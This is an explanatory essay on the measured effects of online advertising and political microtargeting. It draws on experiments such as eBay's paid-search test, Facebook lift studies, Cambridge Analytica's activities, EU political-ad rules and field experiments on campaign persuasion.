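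RTM won without having to prove that the bookmaker knew he was addicted, because the ruling depended on whether his own consent was freely given. Still, the company had detailed records of how often he bet and how much he lost, and British licensing rules require gambling companies to look for signs of harm. Its safeguards did not stop the emails. A model built to predict which customers will deposit more money would tend to rate a compulsive gambler highly, for much the same reasons that he should worry a safety team. Unless the company gives the safety check priority over marketing, he is likely to receive more offers as his gambling gets worse.

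## How much ads change what people buy

Some people who buy a tent after seeing an ad would have bought it anyway, for example because they were only waiting for payday. Economists use the term selection when the people who see an ad already differ from the people who don't. Because of selection, a shop that counts every purchase by people who saw its ads will overestimate how much the ads increased sales.

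### What happened when eBay switched off its ads

In early 2012, eBay was paying search engines to show an ad whenever someone searched for its name. A person who typed "eBay shoes" saw an ad for eBay at the top of the page and a free link to eBay just below it. Many people clicked the ad, but they were already on their way to the site. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, about 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links.

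Ads on general searches, such as "used guitar", were more likely to increase sales, because the searcher might not have been thinking of eBay. The company switched these ads off on Google for about two months in roughly 30% of the United States and compared sales there with sales in the rest of the country. Standard estimates of eBay's return on these ads, based on past spending and sales and adjusted for region and season, were above 1,600%. The estimate from the experiment was −63%, a loss of 63 cents for every dollar spent. It was imprecise, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval was a loss of 3%.

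eBay's ads brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, who bought about as much without the ads. A small tent shop's ads may be less wasteful, because eBay was already a household name, while few people search by name for a tent shop they have never heard of.

### Whether statistics can replace an experiment

An advertiser that doesn't want to withhold its ads from anyone could instead compare people who saw an ad with people of the same age, interests and shopping history who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested how well this works in *Close Enough?*, using 663 large advertising experiments on Facebook in the United States.

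In each experiment, Facebook had randomly put some of the advertiser's audience in a control group. The ad still competed in auctions for these people, but when it won, Facebook showed them the runner-up, so they saw what they would have seen if the advertiser had not run the campaign. The researchers then ignored the control group and tried to work out the ad's effect from the remaining people alone, some of whom had seen the ad and some of whom hadn't.

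They tried two methods. Matching estimates each person's probability of seeing the ad and compares people with similar probabilities. Double machine learning also predicts each person's chance of buying and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which the ads raised the number of people who took an action.

| Action | Lift in the experiments | Estimate from double machine learning | Estimate from matching |
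|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means the ads caused about 5 of every 105 purchases by people who saw them, while a lift of 24% would have meant 24 of every 124. An advertiser that believed the higher figure would credit its ads with about four times as many sales as they produced.

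The methods failed even though the researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than advertisers can normally get. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Whether someone sees a particular ad also depends on who else was bidding at that moment and how far the person scrolled. Facebook does not keep a full record of every auction, so researchers can't reconstruct why one person saw the ad and a similar person did not. The errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, who are the most likely to buy anyway.

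The absolute effects were small. For purchases and other final steps, the median effect was about two extra customers for every 10,000 people who saw the ads. A campaign of the median size reached about five million people, where this effect would bring in roughly 1,000 customers. But results varied widely. The median lift for final steps was 147% in the most successful tenth of campaigns and slightly below zero in the least successful tenth.

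These results come from advertisers that chose to run experiments and had at least a million people in the group eligible to see ads, so smaller businesses may see different effects. Moakler worked for Meta, but the main finding is inconvenient for a company that sells ads because it casts doubt on a common way of showing that ads work.

### Why one campaign reveals so little

A shop often cannot tell whether its ads made money, even after running a proper experiment. Most people buy nothing from a particular shop in a given fortnight, while a few spend hundreds of dollars. This variation in spending is far larger than the effect of an ad that costs a few cents per person.

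Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent a total of $2.8 million on ads. The median confidence interval for the return on that money was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer might learn, for example, that its return was between a 40% loss and a 65% profit.

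An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. The retailer spends 14 cents per person on ads and keeps half of each dollar of sales as profit. To earn a 25% return, it needs 17.5 cents of extra profit per person, or 35 cents of extra sales. The average person spends $7 with the retailer during the campaign, and the standard deviation, which measures how much spending varies between people, is $75.

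We can use these figures to calculate how many people the experiment needs in each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the difference in average sales that the experiment has to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*. If *σ* is $75 and *δ* is 35 cents, each group needs about 720,000 people.

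That experiment could show that the ads had some effect, but the retailer wants to know whether they were worth the money. Ads that only break even bring in 28 cents of sales per person, so the experiment has to detect a difference of 7 cents. Because the formula squares *δ*, a difference one fifth as large requires 25 times as many people.

| What the retailer wants to distinguish | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
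|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect at all | 35 cents | 720,000 |
| A 25% return from breaking even | 7 cents | 18 million |
| A 25% return from a 20% return | 1.4 cents | 450 million |

The last experiment would need more people than live in the United States. The middle one is possible, but showing the ads to 18 million people would cost about $2.5 million, almost as much as the ads in all 25 real experiments combined.

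Facebook experiments are larger, but often not large enough. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the median experiment included 7.4 million people, and the median control group was a tenth of the total. Such an experiment is about as informative as one with two equal groups of 1.3 million people each. With it, the retailer in the example could probably detect the effect of the ads but could not tell whether they made a profit.

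The difficulty may be less severe for small firms and new products, which Lewis and Rao exclude from their conclusion. Researchers can also reduce the noise by combining many experiments, as Wernerfelt and colleagues did to measure the value of purchase reports. The average effect of ads can therefore be estimated fairly well, but an individual shop has little idea what its own ads do.

Similar arithmetic shows why a little selection can ruin an estimate. Suppose an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 of profit. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. Now suppose that, without the ad, 1% of people in general would buy, but 1.1% of the people the system targets would. That gap is one person in 1,000, six times the effect the ad needs to break even. Lewis and Rao say that a 10% difference in the chance of buying would make the gap 600 times the effect, but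 that is true only if the difference is ten percentage points.

### Ads matched to personality

Some advertisers hope to make ads more effective by matching them to people's personalities. The best-known evidence comes from three experiments that Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017 as *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Because they could not give personality tests to millions of strangers, they aimed Facebook ads at people whose Likes were typical of a certain personality trait, such as introversion or extraversion.

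The largest experiment tested ads for beauty products on women in Britain. The ad for extraverts had the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and the ad for introverts said "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Each ad ran with both audiences, and women were 54% more likely to buy when the ad matched their presumed personality.

Only 390 of the 3.1 million people who saw the ads bought anything, so the effect was small in absolute terms. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, the matched ads led to roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 people and the mismatched ads to roughly 10. The table gives similar estimates for the other experiments, which advertised phone games. In the last experiment, the researchers compared an ad written for introverts with the game's standard ad.

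| Product | People reached | Purchases or installs | Relative gain from matching | Approximate gain per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 390 | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword game | 84,176 | 500 | 31% | 160 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 1,837 | 20% | 60 |

Five more purchases per 100,000 people are still worth having if a second version of the ad costs little to make. But nearly everyone ignored the ads, matched or not. Every group in the experiments saw an ad, so we can't tell how many of the buyers would have bought the product anyway.

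In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned people to the ads. Facebook's software chose who saw each ad, so the matched ads could have looked more effective because the software showed them to people who were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

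The beauty experiment gives some support to the claim that personality matching works. Each ad did better with the audience it was written for. If the software had merely shown one ad to better customers, that ad should have done better with both audiences. But the software optimised each combination of ad and audience separately, so it may have found better customers for the matched ones. Random assignment would have ruled this out. Personality matching probably does help a little, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gain came from the words and how much from the choice of people.

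### Whether buyers gain or lose

An ad can increase sales without making the buyer better off. One way to look for harm is to ask whether people would be happier with no ads at all. From 2013, Facebook kept ads out of the main feed of a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared these people with users who saw the usual ads. In 2022, the study offered 53,083 people in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They were told that a random sample of those who accepted would be offered real money. If ads made Facebook much less pleasant, people without ads should have demanded more money to give it up.

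The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. Chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads on Facebook's monthly value to users ran from a $3.06 decrease to a $1.25 increase. Even a $3.06 decrease would be less than Facebook earned per month from its average user in Europe ($5.12) or in the United States and Canada ($16.10).

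The experiment is good evidence that ads don't spoil Facebook for the typical user, but weaker evidence about how ads affect what people buy. A woman who bought a leaky tent after seeing an ad might blame the tent shop and value Facebook as much as before. The experiment compared ordinary ads with none, so it can't show whether targeted ads are better or worse for people than untargeted ones. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, a fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had received gifts from the company.

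People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so ads seem to be a mild deterrent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social media advertising loads as prices*, found something similar without relying on Meta to remove the ads. They gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension. For some users, it hid 82% of ads, which increased their time on the platform by only 6%. For others, it replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that targeting improves the match between people and ads, and that users object less to seeing ads than to paying money.

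A better-matched ad does not necessarily offer a better deal. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, asked people for links from ads they had seen while browsing. Research assistants then searched Google for similar products. Across two experiments, nearly 1,000 participants each evaluated products from their own ads, alternatives from the search results and products chosen at random, in mixed order.

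The advertised products cost more than those from search and came from lower-quality sellers. In the second experiment, prices in ads were 25% higher on average and F-rated sellers were significantly more common, according to Li Jiang's conference discussion of the study. Participants found the advertised products more relevant than random ones and were keener to buy them, but mainly because they had already searched for those products.

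Whether an ad helps therefore depends on what the person would have done without it. The researchers estimated that buyers would gain more from the advertised products than from random ones, but less than from products they could find by searching. An ad for a tent could be useful to someone who would never have thought of buying one, but it could distract someone who was about to compare prices and lead them to pay more.

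Schnadower Mustri and colleagues studied display ads in the Chrome browser and warn that their findings may not apply to social media. Large sellers dominated the search results, so banning targeted ads might make it harder for small sellers to find customers.

*The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking* (Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2023) reports another field experiment, in which some people were asked to install an ad blocker and others to remove theirs. Those who installed one reported fewer regrets about their purchases and better well-being, while those who removed one were less satisfied with their recent purchases. These findings bear more directly on buying than the price people put on Facebook, but they rely on self-reports, and participants knew whether they had a blocker. Someone who dislikes ads might report feeling better because she expected to.

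A three-month American experiment described in *Advertising and the Cost of Search* could isolate the effect of targeting, which blocking all ads does not do. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no display ads, ads chosen without tracking the user, or the ordinary web with targeted ads. They also collected participants' purchase histories and asked them how satisfied they were with what they bought.

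Ads also pay for services that people use for free. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reviews evidence on what happens to those services when privacy rules limit targeting. One study found that the rate of new apps entering Google's store fell by 47.2% after the EU's main privacy law took effect. Another found that the number of apps in Apple's store fell after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, but later rose above its previous level. A study that covers only a short period could therefore overstate the lasting damage from privacy rules.

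Alessandro Acquisti helped write this review, the price comparison and the study of ad blockers, while Meta employees helped write the most reassuring study. The evidence on each side would be stronger if independent researchers had repeated the work, though these ties don't make any of the studies wrong.

### Whether the industry oversells its power

In his 2020 book *Subprime Attention Crisis*, Tim Hwang, who used to work for Google, argued that online advertising was a bubble. He compared automated ad trading to the trade in risky American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In both markets, buyers couldn't easily inspect what they were buying, and middlemen profited while prices stayed high. Hwang pointed to ads that nobody saw, clicks from fraudulent software and the spread of ad blockers. He feared a sudden crash that would hurt the free services that depend on ads. He wanted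 independent research into how well ads work so that the market could shrink gradually.

The experiments support much of his complaint about measurement. eBay's ads seemed hugely profitable until the company switched them off, and the methods that Gordon and colleagues tested greatly overstated the typical effect. Few advertisers would discover such errors. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), most firms don't or can't measure the effects of their ads with experiments or similarly reliable methods. Using a control group means giving up some possible sales, and a marketing manager who shows that her ads do nothing may lose her budget.

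Still, online ads often had a measurable effect in these experiments. The researchers measured 1,673 effects across the 663 Facebook experiments, and 1,160 were positive and statistically significant. Even a small lift can be profitable if the ads are cheap enough. Wernerfelt and colleagues found a median cost of about $38 per extra customer, which is a good price for a shop that earns $100 from a customer over several years but not for one that earns $20.

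The evidence on targeting is also mixed. Moradi and colleagues cite a study which found that after the EU restricted the use of personal data, online ads there became 65% less effective at changing whether people said they intended to buy. They also cite a report from Ster, the Dutch public broadcaster's advertising company, which found no significant difference in clicks or conversions after it removed tracking cookies. Hwang's argument is weaker for Meta and Google, which have logged-in users and can run experiments on millions of them, than for ads on other companies' websites, where fraud is easier and brokers' profiles are often wrong.

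The crash Hwang predicted has not happened, and world advertising spending is still growing fast. This counts against the prediction, but it does not show that the ads work, since advertisers who can't measure their returns may keep overpaying for years.

Firms might also have a reason to keep buying ads that add little to total sales. Moradi and colleagues suggest that advertisers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by advertising but all would be better off if none did. Suppose two shops each sell 100 tents and make $20 on each one. Either can spend $150 on ads that win 10 customers from the other. Whatever its rival does, a shop makes $200 more from sales if it advertises, which leaves it $50 ahead after paying for the ads. But if both advertise, each still sells 100 tents and is $150 worse off than if neither had.

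An experiment that withheld one shop's ads from a random group would correctly find that the ads were profitable for that shop. But it would count the 10 tents as extra sales, even though the customers would otherwise have bought tents from the other shop. The lifts on Facebook have the same limitation, because each experiment removed only one advertiser's ads. They show that ads can change where people buy, but they don't measure how much more people buy in total.

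## How campaigns choose voters and messages

A candidate can win an election by taking votes from a rival, whereas an ad that only takes customers from a rival shop doesn't increase total sales. Few campaigns can afford to contact everyone, so they try to work out whose vote they could change. American campaigns have unusually good data for this, starting with a public list of voters.

### The voter file

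A state's official voter file lists each person's address and date of birth, and the elections in which they voted. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) explains what campaigns add to it. David Nickerson had directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign.

Campaigns supplement the official voter file with census figures for each voter's neighbourhood and past election results for the local precinct. They also buy commercial data, mainly to get current phone numbers, because those in the file can be 20 years old. A volunteer can reach 10 to 15 people an hour by phone, but only two to four by knocking on doors.

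Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases costs more and covers few voters. Most such details add nothing to a prediction that is already based on past behaviour. A woman's income, for example, is little help in predicting whether she will vote if the campaign already knows how often she has voted.

The most useful information tends to come from voters themselves, when they donate, volunteer or answer a canvasser's questions. If someone opens emails about taxes twice as often as other emails, the campaign knows to talk to them about taxes. But a campaign sees only its own donors and volunteers, so it is better at recognising supporters than opponents. According to Nickerson and Rogers, two to three times as many voters typically get the highest support scores as the lowest.

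### Scores for support, turnout and persuadability

Campaigns produce support scores by surveying a sample of voters and predicting everyone else's views, much as George W. Bush's campaign did in 2004. *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, describes companies that run thousands of surveys a week and sell the scores by subscription.

A support score runs from 0 to 100. Of 100 people with a score of 70, about 70 should prefer the candidate. Half the people with a score of 50 may be firm supporters and half firm opponents whom the campaign can't tell apart from its data, so the score does not mean that someone is undecided. A turnout score estimates how likely a person is to vote, mostly from how often they have voted before.

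A persuadability score predicts how much contact would change what a person does. Analysts call the model behind it an uplift model, because it estimates a difference:

uplift = *P*(votes for the candidate if contacted) − *P*(votes for the candidate if not contacted)

Measuring how a message changes voters' support takes an experiment, as it does with ads. The campaign calls a random group of voters with the message, leaves a similar group alone, and later asks both groups whom they support. In the simplest method, analysts fit one model to each group and subtract one model's prediction for a voter from the other's. The difference estimates the incremental effect, which Meta's auction doesn't account for when it favours Ana, who was going to buy the tent anyway.

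Suppose a campaign pays $2 a call and has $20,000 to spend on one of three groups of 10,000 voters.

| Voters | Support score | Vote for her without a call | Vote for her after a call | Votes gained | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, always vote | 98 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 10 | $2,000 |
| Loyal, often stay at home | 90 | 40% | 42% | 200 | $100 |
| Mixed views, always vote | 50 | 48% | 49% | 100 | $200 |

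A campaign that called its likeliest supporters would spend the whole $20,000 to gain 10 votes. Calling the loyal voters who often stay at home would gain 200. Calling the regular voters with mixed views would gain only 100, but most of those votes would otherwise have gone to her opponent. The opponent would therefore lose about 100 votes, and the candidate's lead would grow by roughly as much as if she had called the stay-at-homes. A call can also lose votes, for example by annoying a wavering supporter. The campaign should not call such people, who have a negative uplift score.

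Good uplift scores are hard to produce. If voters are evenly divided, then by the formula used for advertising experiments, detecting an average effect of two percentage points requires about 9,800 completed surveys in each group. Finding out whether the effect is two points larger for women than for men requires four times as many. Results from turnout experiments also arrive after election day, so they can only help in the next election. Nickerson told The Intercept (2015) that it was not possible to quantify the value big data added to campaigns.

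### From the list to the screen

A campaign can give its chosen names to canvassers or upload them to a platform, which matches them to accounts as it would a shop's customer list. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Vote Leave campaign gave personal data to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, which used it to build lookalike audiences on Facebook. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reported this to Parliament and said the company could use estimates of voters' persuadability to guide its targeting.

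The platform's delivery software then selects which people on the list see the ad. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2021) measured the software's effect using more than $13,000 worth of Facebook ads for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic nomination. Most were copies of the candidates' own ads.

In one test, researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and asked Facebook to optimise the ads for clicks. Democrats made up 69% of the people who saw an ad for Bernie Sanders and 39% of those who saw an ad for Donald Trump. The 2019 draft of the study also included a neutral ad encouraging people to vote, and 47% of the people who saw it were Democrats.

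This sorting suits a campaign that wants donations from its supporters, but not one that wants to change minds. The researchers therefore ran other ads set to reach as many different people as possible. They showed each ad to two audiences, one that Facebook considered liberal and one conservative, with a budget of $100 a day for each. After a week, reaching 1,000 liberals had cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad. Among conservatives, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad 17,964. Prices rose steeply as the ads reached more of each audience. Reaching the same number of people cost between 2 and 3.5 times as much with the other side's ad.

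People's reactions to the ads could not fully explain the higher price. The researchers also made ads that looked identical, with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Everyone who clicked went to the same government website, but Facebook's crawler, the program that checks where an ad leads, received a copy of either Trump's or Sanders's campaign page. Reaching the first 1,000 people on the other political side still cost 1.4 times as much. Facebook's software must have been using the hidden page to predict who would find the ad relevant.

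The researchers found no significant skew when they targeted lists of political donors, and the skew was usually smaller in larger audiences. They could measure only their own ads, and an established campaign might have paid different prices.

Even so, an ad platform's delivery software can reduce the benefit of an uplift model. If a Democratic campaign uploads a list of persuadable voters and asks the platform to maximise clicks, the software may show the ad mostly to those who already resemble Democrats. The campaign would then pay to reach the people on its list who least need persuading.

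Real parties also pay different prices to reach people. *The Cost of Reach* describes an experiment in which three Dutch parties ran 135 identical ads from their own accounts during the 2022 municipal elections. One party paid about 9% to 11% less than the others to reach 1,000 people. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost more to reach.

*Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) analysed 81,549 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election. Of these, 72.3% used targeting beyond age, sex and location. Parties spent more on ads that excluded certain people than on ads that selected people by interest or job. On average, a euro bought 203 impressions for the far-right AfD and 36 for the Greens. The AfD's ads also reached about 13% more men than the party had targeted, while the Greens' ads reached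 5% more women.

These gaps do not prove that Meta's software favoured the AfD. Green voters have above-average incomes, so other advertisers may have bid more to reach them, and the AfD's angrier subjects may have attracted more responses. The researchers trained a model to predict impressions per euro from everything Meta disclosed. The AfD's ads got only 2% more than predicted, but the model's inputs included the party behind each ad, so its predictions may already have reflected any favouritism. The model explained just 40% of the variation between ads, so outsiders cannot account for most of it.

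A later study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections and concentrated on those that did not target either sex. It found that populist parties' ads reached relatively more men, even after adjusting for content, age targeting and competition. The gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider than for other parties, equivalent to an audience that is about 53% male instead of 50%. Populist parties also tend to have more male voters, so the software may have been matching ads to a real difference in interest, as it does with commercial ads.

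### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy owned by the British company SCL, became famous for offering to target voters by personality. According to *The Strategic Use of Microtargeting* (Repp, 2026), the firm's models gave Facebook users personality scores so that campaigns could send them matching messages. Predictions of personality from Facebook data are rough, as the research on Likes showed.

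The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. His quiz app collected information about the people who used it and about their Facebook friends. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had used deception to obtain data on tens of millions of people. The app told its users it would not collect their names or other identifying details, but it did.

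The ICO opened an investigation into political uses of data in May 2017 and examined 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. It concluded in its final letter to Parliament, in October 2020, that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had also bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters. One estimate put the total at more than 130 billion data points. Nickerson and Rogers had found, however, that most purchased details add nothing to a prediction.

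According to the ICO, Cambridge Analytica built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff worried about its leaders' public claims of influence. It made early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, but otherwise had no part in the referendum. The Commissioner said that Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum because it concerned American voters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says*.

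Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for failing to comply with an ICO order, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years.

No one has proven that Cambridge Analytica changed any votes. Ian Lucas, a former British MP, read the letter as confirming that the 2016 Trump campaign had used the unlawfully obtained data (Lucas, 2020, *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*). Even if he is right, using the data did not necessarily make the campaign's messages more persuasive. The ICO was investigating breaches of data protection law, and several senior figures refused to speak to it. The firm's own claims are weak evidence because it was trying to sell its services.

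### Germany's 2025 election

Parties seem to have used much cruder methods in Germany's February 2025 federal election. One campaign specialist told Repp that targeting often used only ten-year age bands, postcodes and estimated income. Another said almost all the parties had declared they did not want to use microtargeting. Repp interviewed only three people, and parties have an obvious reason to play down the practice. Nearly three quarters of the ads in the 2021 election used more detailed targeting.

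Repp argues that social media feeds now do much of the targeting without parties having to pay for it. Between November 2024 and election day, the Greens spent the most on Google and Meta ads, about €4.3 million. But a study by the newspaper Die Zeit found that other parties dominated the videos platforms recommended to users aged 21 to 25. The table shows the spending figures alongside the study's results.

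| Party | Spending on Google and Meta ads | Share of parties' videos posted | Share of parties' videos recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | €1.71 million | 24.1% | 14.1% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | €1.77 million | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| AfD (far right) | €0.94 million | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| Die Linke (left-wing) | €0.48 million | 9.7% | 27.6% |

This is microtargeting only in a loose sense, because the parties did not choose who saw the videos. The figures also do not show that the software favoured the political extremes, since the AfD and Die Linke may have made videos that young people preferred. Still, a party that posts a video gets something much like ad delivery without paying for it.

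### AI-made ads in the 2026 US midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, AI's most visible effect was on how ads were made. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in 2024. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose the use of AI. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the spending (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

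One ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an artificial version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. The ad drew on Talarico's real remarks but put them in an invented scene. A notice 20 seconds into the ad said that AI had generated some of the video (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Talarico said the ad contained lies about him.

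These totals leave out the last three weeks of the campaign, when advertising is usually heaviest. They were only about 1% of all campaign advertising spending, which had passed $10 billion by late October.

An AI-made ad is not necessarily targeted. A campaign can use AI to make a single video and show it to a whole state, or use a voter file to choose who receives a leaflet that a person wrote. Spending averaged more than $600,000 for each of the 220 videos, so most of the money clearly went on showing the same few messages to large audiences. AI makes it cheaper to produce a different version for each group of voters, but the Wesleyan figures do not show how often campaigns did so.

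### The EU's limits on political targeting

The EU's regulation on political advertising restricts the use of personal data much more tightly than American law does. Since October 2025, anyone who uses such data to target or deliver a political ad online must have collected it from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, the regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions. It also bans using personal data to target people more than a year below voting age.

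A party therefore cannot buy a list of strangers and upload it to a platform to target political ads. Using support scores would also be legally risky, because they estimate people's political opinions. The restrictions cover both the audience the party chooses and the platform's own delivery software, but they do not stop a canvasser from choosing which doors to knock on.

Each political ad must also carry a label that states who paid for it, which election or issue it concerns, and whether it uses targeting. The law's definition of political advertising can include ads about proposed legislation, so a platform has to identify many ads that name no party or candidate.

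Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta followed in July 2025, blaming "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties", and ended political, electoral and social issue ads there that October. Its decision affected charities and campaign groups as well as parties. The law still allows political ads that use no personal data, so it did not require either company to stop selling them.

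The Dutch general election of 29 October 2025 took place less than three weeks after the law began to apply in full. Parties could no longer officially buy political ads from Meta or Google, but they could still post for free or advertise elsewhere. Repp notes that unpaid posts, much influencer activity and campaigns' internal AI tools largely fall outside the regulation. If other elections resemble Germany's in 2025, the loss of paid ads will hurt parties like the Greens, which spent heavily on them, more than parties whose videos spread without payment.

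The withdrawal also makes campaigns harder to study. Both studies by Bär and colleagues relied on Meta's public library of political ads, which includes the age and sex of the people who saw each one. Platforms publish no comparable breakdown for a party's unpaid videos.

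## What political ads and targeting do to votes

A campaign can choose its voters and messages carefully and still not change what anyone does. Even if its messages have an effect, a message tailored to a voter may work no better than one sent to everybody. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in American elections.

### Experiments in real campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviews 40 earlier field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, home visits and ads, and adds nine new ones on canvassing. These experiments compared the votes or voting intentions of people contacted by a campaign with those of a control group. The table gives the averages from the earlier experiments.

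| Election and timing of contact | Average effect on vote share (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

In the last two months of a general election, campaigns persuaded about one in 800 of the voters they contacted. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence is about one in 175. Earlier contact seemed to work better at first, and its average effect becomes clearly positive if one study of seven kinds of advertising is left out. But the effect had faded in the two studies with later follow-ups.

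Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain much of this pattern. By autumn, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the arguments they care about, so a leaflet adds little. In primaries and ballot measures, voters have no party label to follow, so they are easier to persuade.

Rival campaigns probably don't explain the lack of effect near general elections. A rival would have had to reply to the contacted voters and not the others to cancel out the contact in an experiment, without knowing who was in which group. The review is much weaker evidence about online ads, because only two of the experiments near general elections tested them.

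### From one ad to a whole campaign

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, a study of the 2016 presidential race, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They recruited a new sample of Americans in each of 29 weeks and showed some of them one or two real campaign ads, while a control group watched an ad for car insurance. On average, a political ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain.

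The ads worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and about as well in battleground states as elsewhere. If everyone responds to an ad in much the same way, a campaign gains little by choosing who sees it. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck therefore advised campaigns to think carefully before paying for tailored ads. They did not test whether responses varied with personality or interest in politics.

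Their results suggest that campaigns have more to gain from choosing between ads. They estimated that the true effect on voting intentions varied from ad to ad with a standard deviation of 2 points, nearly three times the average effect. Some ads may therefore be far more persuasive than others. According to Hewitt and colleagues (2024), campaigns can't easily predict which ones, but they can find out by running experiments.

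One pollster compared testing a single ad to judging whether potato chips affect people's health by feeding them one chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much greater exposure. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted people with middling scores for Trump support and turnout, and withheld its ads from a random group. People whom the platforms could match to an account received an average of 754 impressions.

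The experiment covered two million voters. Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among those assigned to see the ads, a difference well within the range of chance. But the ads seem to have affected the two sides differently. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 4% of the time.

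Facebook matched only about 60% of the people on Acronym's list, so the effect on those who saw the ads was probably larger. The cost was still high. Acronym spent $4.46 per matched voter, or about $2,700 for every 1,000 Biden leaners on the list. If the ads led four more of those 1,000 to vote, each additional voter cost about $670.

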